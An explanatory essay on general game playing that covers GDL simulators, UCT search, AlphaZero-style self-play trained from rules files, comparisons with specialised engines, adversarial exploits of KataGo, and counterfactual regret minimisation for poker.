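A GDL file is a set of logical statements, so a program must first turn it into something it can run. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) explain in *CADIAPLAYER* how their program, CadiaPlayer, saves the description to a file and translates it into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. CadiaPlayer then compiles the Prolog code into a library that can list the legal moves in a position, work out the position after a move, and determine whether the game is over and what each player has scored. This library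 is the simulator, which the rest of the program relies on.

Other programs simulate the game with a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, called a propositional network or propnet, which takes the current position and the chosen moves as inputs and outputs the next position. Every game description in the competition has an equivalent circuit because the game is finite and the description is complete. Evaluating the circuit avoids repeating the logical deductions at every move. Genesereth and Björnsson say that compiling a description can speed up a player by orders of magnitude. According to IEEE Spectrum, by 2015 the leading entrants owed their success to better use of the start clock for this kind of processing.

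Some programs also look for structure in the rules. Because the names are scrambled, a program can't recognise a chessboard by the word "board". Fluxplayer, the 2006 winner, uses logic instead, searching for a relation that gives each item at most one successor and never gives two items the same successor (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007, *Fluxplayer*). Such a relation works like counting, where 2 follows 1 and 3 follows 2. If a feature of the position has some contents and two coordinates that each run along such a sequence, it is probably a square on a board. All the sets involved are finite, so the program can prove these properties.

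A program would gain more by discovering that a game consists of two independent games. Suppose every turn consists of one move in each game, with ten choices in each. The combined game has 100 choices per turn, so a search four turns deep must examine 100⁴, or 100 million, lines of play. Searching the two games separately takes 2 × 10⁴, or 20,000. Genesereth and Björnsson say that a program can often find such a split in time proportional to the length of the game's description, but that nobody had yet used the technique effectively in competition. Fluxplayer's developers Haufe, Michulke and colleagues, however, credited its continuing success partly to the detection of subgames and symmetries.

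The program spends whatever remains of the start clock on search, and goes on searching during each turn.

### Heuristics derived from the rules

The early winners searched a few moves ahead and applied a heuristic, as chess programs do, but they had to derive the heuristic from the rules. Popular choices included mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, and inverse mobility, which favors positions that leave the opponent few moves. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, used the start clock to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each general heuristic.

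That method can go badly wrong. In the last game of the 2006 final, a variant of checkers in which players must capture when they can, Cluneplayer gave a heavy weight to inverse mobility, which means restricting the opponent's moves. The most effective way to do this was to offer the opponent pieces to take, so Cluneplayer gave its own pieces away, usually without being able to recapture. A few minutes of practice had not revealed that this heuristic, though sensible for many games, would be disastrous in this one.

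Fluxplayer derived its heuristic from the goal, scoring each position by how close it came to satisfying it. Suppose the goal is a stack of blocks, with a on b, b on c, and c on the table. In ordinary logic the goal is false until all three conditions hold, so a program can't tell a position that meets two of them from one that meets none. Fluxplayer instead gave each true condition a value somewhat below 1 and each false one a value somewhat above 0. If those values are 0.9 and 0.1, and "and" is treated as multiplication, a position that meets two conditions scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, while one that meets a single condition scores only 0.009.

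Multiplication alone would fail on long goals, because ten true conditions at 0.9 each give about 0.35, which looks more false than true. Schiffel and Thielscher therefore set a minimum above 0.5 for any combination whose parts are all true. They also use a more flexible formula than multiplication. If the program has found a board, it measures how far a piece is from its target square. If it has found a quantity, it measures how far the count is from the required number. It also gives a lower score to positions that end the game before the goal is reached.

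Schiffel and Thielscher checked the method against more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. Fluxplayer did better than its own average in games with a concrete goal or with partial credit for reaching part of it, and it far outscored its rivals in games where the goal involved a quantity. It did poorly when the goal gave little indication of what a good position looks like halfway through the game. Chess has such a goal, since the definition of checkmate does not indicate that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

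### Random playouts and the UCT formula

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 without any heuristic for evaluating positions. It judged a move by simulating the rest of the game many times, largely with random moves for both sides, and averaging the scores. Each simulated game is called a playout. Random play is poor, but it is equally poor for both sides, so the side with the better position tends to win more often.

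Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by directing playouts towards promising moves. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the average result of each move it has tried. Each playout starts from the current position and follows the tree, then continues with random moves to the end of the game. The program adds one new position to the tree and updates the averages along the path.

The difficulty is deciding which move to follow inside the tree. A program that always followed the best average might abandon a good move after one unlucky playout. CadiaPlayer uses a rule called UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees. In position s, it follows the move a with the largest value of

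Q(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average score so far of move a in position s, N(s) is the number of playouts that have passed through s, N(s, a) is the number of those that then took move a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C sets how much the program explores. Björnsson and Finnsson used C = 40, with game scores from 0 to 100. The program first tries any move that has no playouts yet.

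Suppose 100 playouts have passed through a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Playouts | Average score | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 62 | 11.1 | 73.1 |
| Y | 30 | 55 | 15.7 | 70.7 |
| Z | 10 | 48 | 27.1 | 75.1 |

The program tries Z next, even though Z has the worst average, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If the new playout ends in a loss, Z's average falls to 43.6 and its bonus to 25.9, for a total of 69.5, and the program tries X next. If the playout ends in a win, Z's total rises to 78.6 and the program tries Z again. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

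Björnsson and Finnsson ran 250-game matches in eight games, with ten seconds per move, to measure what the formula contributes. Against a player that chose its playout moves at random and kept no tree, the UCT player won between 77 per cent (Othello) and 93 per cent (Connect Four and checkers) of its games. Against an opponent that kept a tree but lacked the formula, it still won between 69 and 89 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the formula.

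The competition results give a rough comparison with the older design. In the second half of the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer took over 85 per cent of the available points, and its closest rivals all finished well under 70. The programs differed in more than their search method, so the margin doesn't isolate the effect of search. The later adoption of Monte Carlo tree search is stronger evidence. According to slides from Reykjavik University (2011), most players before CadiaPlayer were searchers with built-in knowledge, but by then most used Monte Carlo tree search. The French program Ary had adopted UCT by 2008 and won the next two competitions, while CadiaPlayer came sixth and third. CadiaPlayer won again in 2012.

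A characteristic weakness of random playouts is that they overrate moves that work only if the opponent blunders. In Breakthrough, a game of pawns on a chessboard, the first player to reach the far side wins. Björnsson and Finnsson show a position in which Black can push a pawn to within two steps of the far side, and White's only good reply is to capture it. Random play usually misses that reply, so the program rates the push highly until it has run many playouts on it.

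CadiaPlayer's developers reduced the problem by having the program record how well each move does on average, whatever the position, and favour moves with good records during playouts. If capturing on a certain square refutes an attack in one position, it will often do so in similar ones. The improved version beat plain UCT in 89 per cent of Breakthrough games and in 76 per cent of games of TCCC, a hybrid of chess, checkers, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The change made no difference in Connect Four itself. The Breakthrough figure slightly overstates the method's general benefit, because the developers thought of it after watching their program fail at that game.

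Chess-like games were harder because two random players can shuffle pieces around for a very long time, which makes each playout slow and its result nearly meaningless. Cutting playouts short would help only if the program could judge an unfinished game, which requires a heuristic. In later work on CadiaPlayer, Finnsson and Björnsson reported that combining several learned biases helped in chess-like games too. The method also failed on large puzzles, because random moves hardly ever reach the solution and the program gets no sign that it is getting closer.

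### What it costs to interpret the rules

Programs play better when they run more playouts. When Björnsson and Finnsson gave one of two identical players twice the thinking time, it won between 63 and 78 per cent of games, depending on the game, and the benefit did not shrink at the longer time limits they tried. Because general simulators are slow, they seriously handicap the programs that use them.

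Kowalski, Miernik and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reasoning in Regular Boardgames*, measured how slow such programs are. They counted random playouts per second on one processor core for several general systems and for C++ code they had written by hand for individual games. Their own system, Regular Boardgames, describes a game as a pattern of elementary actions on a board, such as "step left" or "check that this square is empty", and compiles the pattern into C++. Ludii, a system from Maastricht University, aims to encode all the traditional strategy games in recorded history.

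| Game | GDL (propnet) | Ludii | Regular Boardgames | Hand-written code | Hand-written ÷ GDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 46,896 | 38,544 | 804,326 | 2,139,403 | 46 |
| Breakthrough | 2,711 | 2,344 | 43,575 | 157,333 | 58 |
| Checkers | 3,429 | 2,830 | 59,335 | 231,252 | 67 |
| Othello | 370 | 757 | 13,910 | 182,228 | about 490 |
| Chess | 43 | 88 | 935 | not measured | |

(The rules of a few games differ slightly between systems, and the checkers row treats each jump of a multiple capture as a separate move.)

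A rough calculation shows how these factors could affect results in Breakthrough. With twice the time, CadiaPlayer won about two games in three, or odds of 2 to 1. If each further doubling of time also doubled the odds, a player with the hand-written simulator would win about 58 games for each one it lost against an otherwise identical player with the slower GDL simulator. The true figure is probably lower, since the gains must diminish eventually.

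GDL is slow because each description must define everything, even numbers, and the program must work through those definitions at every step. Some rules are especially awkward, such as the capture of surrounded groups in Go or the requirement in some kinds of checkers to make the longest possible series of captures. Kowalski and colleagues note that GDL collections often contain simplified versions of such games under the familiar names. The "checkers" that a general player handles may therefore differ slightly from the game that Schaeffer's team solved.

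Newer languages have recovered much of the lost speed. Regular Boardgames was between 2.7 and 13 times slower than the hand-written code, instead of 46 to 490 times. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's successor, which is faster still. It runs 1,572 chess playouts per second, against 995 for Regular Boardgames and 113 for Ludii on the same computer, and it also covers games with dice and hidden cards. Hand-written code is not always faster. Ai Ai, a program whose author codes most of its games individually in Java, ran chess at about a quarter of the speed of Regular Boardgames in the 2020 study, partly because it checked for repeated positions. Recently, people have begun asking language models to write such code from the rules.

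The 2020 speeds leave out the time needed to prepare the simulator, which counts against the start clock in a competition, although Regular Boardgames needed only about seven seconds to compile chess. More importantly, speed depends on how a person has written the rules. In Amazons, a player moves a queen and then shoots an arrow. Describing this as two successive decisions instead of one made playouts more than six times faster in Regular Boardgames, and a finer division made them fourteen times faster. With Regular Games, a description of the board game Pentago written for the system ran at 43,875 playouts per second, while an automatic translation of the same game from the older language ran at 500. A description of the rules can therefore include useful human work even if it contains no strategy.

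Ludii's language has a few thousand keywords, many of which stand for common features of games. This keeps game descriptions short and lets agents take heuristics directly from the keywords, but a game with a new kind of rule may require someone to extend the language first.

### How far behind the specialists?

In chess, a program using the fastest kind of GDL simulator runs 43 playouts per second, or about 2,600 in a one-minute turn. A typical position has roughly 35 moves with 35 replies to each, so the program can run about two random playouts for every move and reply if it spreads them evenly. Deep Blue would have evaluated 12 billion positions in the same minute, with a heuristic tuned for chess. Each playout passes through many positions, but the total is still far below 12 billion.

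Speed explains only part of the difference. The strongest Go programs of the time, such as MoGo and Crazy Stone, also used Monte Carlo tree search, but their playouts used patterns specific to Go, some written by people and others learned beforehand. These patterns covered many of the situations where only one reply works. CadiaPlayer had to discover such patterns during the game. It also started each match afresh, launching a new process and suspending the old one. A program from the University of Texas tried to carry knowledge from one game to similar ones, and it placed well in the early competitions but never won.

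IEEE Spectrum judged that general players would probably not be competitive with specialised programs at Go or poker, but it cited no match between them. At least for chess, the simulation speeds alone make the result of such a match easy to predict, though a proper measurement would still be informative.

Researchers in general game playing reply that they never aimed for peak strength. Thielscher (2008), in *General Game Playing*, points out that Deep Blue couldn't play a decent game of tic-tac-toe. Michael Genesereth of Stanford, who started the competition, asks whether the intelligence of a specialised program lies in the program or in the programmer who invented its method. On this view, a general player should be tested against someone who has also just read the rules. A human won the first such match, in 2005, and machines won all the later ones that Genesereth and Björnsson record.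 These were demonstrations against single volunteers, so they show little more than that general players could play an unfamiliar game competently.

The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that a program with only the rules can, within minutes, match one that people have built for the game. The skill also did not transfer easily to other fields. Genesereth hoped for applications such as the analysis of laws and company rules, but he and Björnsson admitted that the technology was not widely used outside the competition. The organisers suspended the event after 2016. By then the number of papers on GDL was falling, and Miernik and colleagues give the slowness of the language as one reason. Some researchers had already moved on to harder versions of the task, in which a program must work out the rules from sample games.

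Whether a general or a specialised program plays better depends heavily on the time between the publication of the rules and the first move. Ten minutes after someone invents a game, the general player wins by default because no specialised engine exists yet. In chess, specialised engines have had decades of development and win easily. The competition's time limits excluded the intermediate case, in which a general program trains on a single game for days, but researchers later tried AlphaZero-style training on GDL files.

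## Can one learning method master chess and Go from the rules?

The programs in the Stanford competition had minutes to prepare for a game, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go through three days of self-play. It won all 100 games it played against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. People still had to encode each game by hand for both programs, and later researchers tried to eliminate that step.

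### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a position s and outputs a list p of move probabilities and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The network's weights, θ, start with random values, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

The program chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as CadiaPlayer did. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, changed the search in two ways. They dropped the random playouts: when a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and v takes the place of the playout's score. They also let the network's probabilities steer the search. In position s, a simulation follows the move a with the largest value of

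Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The symbols mean the same as in CadiaPlayer's formula, except that Q(s, a) now averages the network's evaluations instead of playout scores. The new term, P(s, a), is the probability the network gave the move. CadiaPlayer had to try every move at least once, but the new formula lets the search almost ignore a move with a very low probability, which saves a lot of work on Go's 361-point board.

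When the search ends, the share of simulations that went to each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. The program picks its move according to π and plays on until the game is over and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The last penalises large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising individual games.

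Here is an invented position with three legal moves, after 25 simulations, with C = 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.20 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the positions after B have turned out better, so the next simulation follows B. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. If the averages stayed the same, about 701 of the 800 would go to B, 94 to A and 5 to C, so π would be roughly 88 per cent for B, 12 per cent for A and 1 per cent for C.

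Suppose the program plays B and the same side goes on to win, so z = 1. If the network's estimate was v = 0.10, the first term of the loss is 0.9² = 0.81. The second term is 1.47, and it would fall to 0.40 if p matched π exactly. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with a higher probability for B and can use its simulations to look further ahead. One game is weak evidence for B, since the opponent may have blundered afterward, but training averages over millions of games.

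Finished games supply correct results, which keep the network from merely reinforcing its random first outputs. The network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end of a game. The search then uses those evaluations to estimate the value of somewhat earlier positions, and so on towards the opening. This resembles backward induction, except that the values are approximate and the program learns only about the kinds of positions its own games reach.

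Search remains important after training. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone, playing the most probable move without search, reached 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

### What dropping the human games achieved

The earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, took several months to train. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method but also used human games and handcrafted features.

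The designs had changed too, so these scores don't measure the value of human data on its own. Silver and colleagues trained the network designs of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero on the same set of games. A more modern kind of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the older design's two separate networks into one added about another 600. A good part of the 100–0 score is therefore due to better engineering by people.

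In a cleaner test, the researchers trained a copy of the new network to predict moves in human games. It predicted 54 per cent of professional players' moves, against 49 per cent for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though human beginners learn them almost at once. Ladders are long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board.

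### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero dropped several features that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in one direction, so AlphaZero didn't use it, even for Go.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the full account of 2018, that training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. During the 9 hours of chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, just to generate the games. That makes 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

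| Match | Time allowed | Hardware | Result for the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) v AlphaGo Lee | 2 hours each, plus overtime | 4 TPUs v 48 TPUs | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) v AlphaGo Master | 2 hours each, plus overtime | 4 TPUs each | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2017 | 1 minute per move | 4 TPUs v 64 processor threads | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
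| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2018 | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores v 44 cores | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero v Elmo (shogi), 2018 | as above | as above | won 91.2 per cent |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero (3 days), 2018 | as above | 4 TPUs and 44 cores each | won 61 per cent |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, set out the main objections to the 2017 chess result in a comment that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Each move had a fixed limit of one minute, so Stockfish couldn't use its code for deciding when a position needs extra time. The version of Stockfish was a year old. It ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table, which stores positions it has already examined, was far too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called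 the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", because Stockfish ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy.

The 2018 match dealt with most of this. Stockfish could manage its own time and had the same number of cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading competition for chess programs. It also had 32 gigabytes of hash memory instead of one, and access to endgame tables, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero also won all of DeepMind's further matches, which were played against a newer development version, against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from set opening positions.

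Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero still won, but its share of the points fell from 64 to 57.5 per cent. Its lead dropped from about 100 Elo points to about 50, so the conditions of the first match may have accounted for half of the margin.

One 2018 experiment gives some idea of how much the difference in hardware matters. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and AlphaZero still won overall. At full speed it examined 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned heuristic made up for searching far fewer positions.

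In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the one trained for 40, so the result is weaker than it looks. It still shows that, with enough computing power, the more general program could match one that used the board's symmetry.

### What people still built in

Some of AlphaZero's built-in knowledge came up earlier, such as the handling of castling. The full list is longer:

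- **Input.** For chess, the network receives 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions: six for each side's types of piece and two for repetitions. The other seven give the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress.
- **Moves.** Another 73 grids represent the possible moves from each square: 56 for moves in a straight line, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. This makes 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.
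- **Network design.** The network is convolutional, a type that researchers developed for recognising images. It applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board, which suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and captures depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move.
- **Settings.** An automatic procedure tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero reused them for all three games. The exceptions were the exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.
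- **The simulator.** People programmed the rules. The chess version played 44 million training games. If each lasted about 100 turns, at 800 simulations per turn, the simulator had to work out some 3.5 trillion moves.
- **The choice of rules.** Human scoring methods in Go assume that the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and random players never do. The researchers therefore trained the program with a scoring rule that is defined for any final position.

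Some of these items matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grids for chess moves with a plain list, the program trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. The assumption that the game takes place on a grid probably matters more. DeepMind also trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and AlphaZero can't start learning a new game until someone has written an encoding for it.

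### Building the network from the rules file

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020) automated the encoding. Their program converts a GDL file into a propositional network, the circuit of logic gates that general players use as a simulator. The value of every gate, true or false, becomes an input to the neural network. The games they tested had 1,000 to 5,000 such inputs.

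A simple procedure determines the rest of the design. Each layer of the network is half the size of the one before, down to a layer of 50 units. Each player then has a separate branch, which widens until it has one output for each of that player's possible moves, plus an output for the expected score. Because every player has a branch, the program can handle three-player games, games with simultaneous moves, and cooperative games, none of which AlphaZero can handle.

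The opponent in the tests was a plain UCT player with random playouts, and both sides had two seconds per move. The researchers tuned their settings on a slightly different version of Connect Four and then tried four games:

- **Breakthrough on a 6 × 6 board.** After 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours on one desktop computer, the program won 49 or 50 of every 50 test games. It did nearly as well when both players had the same number of simulations.
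- **Connect Four.** The program learned to beat UCT but did much less well than in Breakthrough, even though this was the game closest to the one used for tuning. UCT copes better here because there are only about seven moves to choose from, against about 16 in Breakthrough.
- **A three-player Pacman.** The program learned to play the ghosts well. It was less convincing as Pacman, where evading two pursuers takes more planning, but it still did better than UCT overall.
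- **Babel.** Three players build a tower together. A team of three trained programs never did better than a team of three UCT players. Goldwaser and Thielscher suggest that the UCT players happened to coordinate well because they were all alike.

The program therefore learned to play competently from a rules file, without any human work on the particular game. However, basic UCT is a weak standard, the boards were small, and nobody tested the program against a specialised engine. Training also took far longer than the ten minutes a competition allowed, although an hour was enough for a comfortable lead in Breakthrough.

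Generality also limited the network's design. A GDL file doesn't specify which squares are neighbours, so Goldwaser and Thielscher couldn't rely on a convolutional network and connected every unit to every unit in the next layer. Such a network has to learn from examples that a pattern means the same thing in one corner as in another.

Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, looked for a method that needs less computation. Their network evaluates positions but doesn't propose moves, so nobody has to encode the moves. It uses attention, which lets it learn how strongly each square should influence every other square without assuming that neighbours matter most. The training games came from ordinary UCT players, which the fast Regular Boardgames system could run in large numbers. Generating the data took at most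 two hours per game on 20 processor cores.

With 600 simulations per move on each side, the attention network scored 75 per cent against UCT on average over 13 games and board sizes. When UCT had ten times as many simulations, the average fell to 47 per cent. Larger boards were much harder:

| Game | Small board | Medium board | Large board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 99% (6 × 6) | 83% (8 × 8) | 51% (10 × 10) |
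| Hex | 83% (5 × 5) | 76% (7 × 7) | 10% (9 × 9) |

Maras and colleagues also shuffled the squares, so that neighbours on the board were no longer neighbours in the input. The average dropped to 64 per cent for the attention network and from 69 to 56 per cent for a convolutional one. Knowing the board's layout therefore helps, though the method can work without it.

These figures make the networks look stronger than they are, because both players had the same number of simulations, not the same time. In Regular Boardgames a random playout is much faster than a network evaluation, so equal time would favour plain UCT. Both projects ran on small budgets, and a 9 × 9 Hex board is much smaller than a full Go board. The projects show that a program can set up AlphaZero-style learning automatically, but not whether the result would reach AlphaZero's strength with DeepMind's computing power.

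### Specialised engines since AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but in 2018 volunteers began rebuilding it for chess as Leela Chess Zero. Leela started from the rules alone and beat Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship finals of 2019 and 2020, by 53.5 to 46.5 and 52.5 to 47.5, which briefly made it the champion of computer chess.

Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding a neural network small enough to run very fast on an ordinary processor. They later removed the hand-written evaluation entirely, and have trained the network partly on data from Leela. Stockfish has won every TCEC season since. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records that it beat Leela in the 2025 final with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. That is 57.5 per cent of the points, the same share that AlphaZero took from Stockfish in 2018, although TCEC uses unbalanced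 opening positions to reduce draws.

In 2026 Leela failed to reach the final for the first time in many seasons. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that a newer engine, Reckless, took its place. Stockfish won that final 59 to 41. Leela is still close to Stockfish in strength. It scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in the preceding division, though over few games, and Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, lists scores of between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 for Leela in the six earlier finals it lost. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela has also finished ahead of Stockfish in a shorter event with many entrants.

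The specialised engine is therefore ahead again, but only after adopting what the general method had produced. Leela has also become less general, since its developers have spent years adapting its network to chess. The contest was once between human chess knowledge and self-play, but it is now mostly between a small network with a very fast search and a large network with a slow one.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines self-play with specialised knowledge. David Wu described it in 2019 in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Like AlphaZero, it learns only from its own games, but Wu gave its network some facts that AlphaGo Zero had to discover, such as how close a group is to capture and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. The network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end and the winning margin, so it learns far more from each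 game than it would from the win or loss alone.

KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. It overtook ELF OpenGo, a reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo had used thousands of them for two weeks. Much of the saving came from improvements that would work in other games. The rest is a rough measure of the extra computation a general learner needs to reach a similar strength from the rules alone.

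### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A program can be stronger than any human and still play some positions very badly. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that KataGo's network supplied the opponent's replies when the adversary searched ahead. The search could therefore find moves that are poor against a good player but that KataGo answers wrongly.

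The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo superhuman, even though the adversary does not play Go well. Its main trick is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then enclose the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge group. Giving KataGo much more time to search makes the trick less reliable but does not prevent it.

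People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, with no computer help during play.

Self-play probably missed this weakness because it corrects only the mistakes that its own games expose. Two copies of KataGo have little reason to build such rings, and if both misjudge a ring in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake. Measuring exploitability, the most that the best possible opponent could win against a strategy, would reveal the problem, but a high rating against ordinary opponents does not. A perfect player's exploitability is zero, and KataGo's is evidently large.

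KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a fresh adversary against each:

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built ring positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
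| Replacing the convolutional network with one based on attention | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but each failed against an adversary trained against the new version. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The attention network had the same weakness, so the fault doesn't seem to lie only in how a convolutional network processes the board.

The rules of Go determine that the ring is in danger, so a player who had worked out the value of every position could not fall for the trick. KataGo has learned from tens of millions of its own games, but a person who knows one unusual plan can still beat it.

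## Does the same approach work for poker, where cards are hidden?

AlphaZero's method relies on each position having a single value, regardless of what the players did or might have done earlier. Poker positions have no such value, and a player who always makes the same move in the same situation is easy to beat. Researchers therefore developed a different method for poker, which also starts from the rules alone. In 2021 a DeepMind team combined the two methods in one program, but it was weaker than specialized programs at three of its four games.

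### Why ordinary tree search fails

Rock-paper-scissors has no single best move for a search program to find, because the result of each move depends on what the opponent picks at the same moment. If a player always picks rock, opponents will soon start picking paper. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. No opponent can then gain an advantage, even one who knows the strategy.

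Kuhn poker, a toy game from 1950, has the same problem. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, Ann and Bob, each put in one chip and receive one card. In the simplest equilibrium, Ann always begins by checking, which means passing without a bet. Bob can then check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet another chip. If he bets, Ann can call by matching his chip, or fold and lose the one she put in.

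Suppose Ann has the queen and Bob bets. If she folds, she loses one chip. If she calls, she wins two chips when Bob has the jack and loses two when he has the king. If p is the probability that Bob has the jack, calling yields 2p − 2(1 − p) chips on average, which is better than folding when p is above 1/4. Bob always bets with the king, so p depends on how often he bluffs with the jack. If he bluffs a third of the times he has the jack, p is 1/4.

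The value of Ann's position thus depends on what Bob would do with a card he may not have. This is also why both players must randomise. At equilibrium, Bob bluffs with a third of his jacks and Ann calls with a third of her queens. If Bob bluffed more often, Ann should always call with her queen, and he should then stop bluffing. If he bluffed less often, she should always fold it, and he should then always bluff. Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per deal at equilibrium. That figure follows from the rules, so the game as a whole has a definite value.

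A common workaround is to guess the hidden cards many times, search each guess as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. Such a program has no reason to bluff, because its search assumes the opponent can see its weak hand and will call. Information set Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by keeping one set of statistics for all the positions that look the same to the player. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) counts this method among the basic tools of general game playing.

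It can still play badly. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) tested it on Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The least exploitable version tested lost 0.465 chips per hand to an ideal opponent, measured relative to equilibrium play. A player who folded to every bet would lose one chip per hand. Tabular Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, lost about 1.3 chips, more than folding would. A policy-gradient method, which gradually makes successful actions more likely, lost only 0.078.

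### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, approaches an equilibrium through self-play. It keeps a table with an entry for every situation that a player can tell apart from others, such as "I have the jack and Ann has checked". In each round, the algorithm does the following for every situation:

1. It computes the average result of each action against the opponent's current strategy.
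2. It subtracts the average result of the player's own current strategy. The difference is the regret for not having always taken that action.
3. It adds this regret to a running total, R(a), for each action a.
4. It sets the probability of each action for the next round by a formula called regret matching:

π(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

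Here is what happens to Bob's jack when both players start at random:

| Round | Chance that Bob bluffs | Value of betting | Value of checking | Value of his strategy | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

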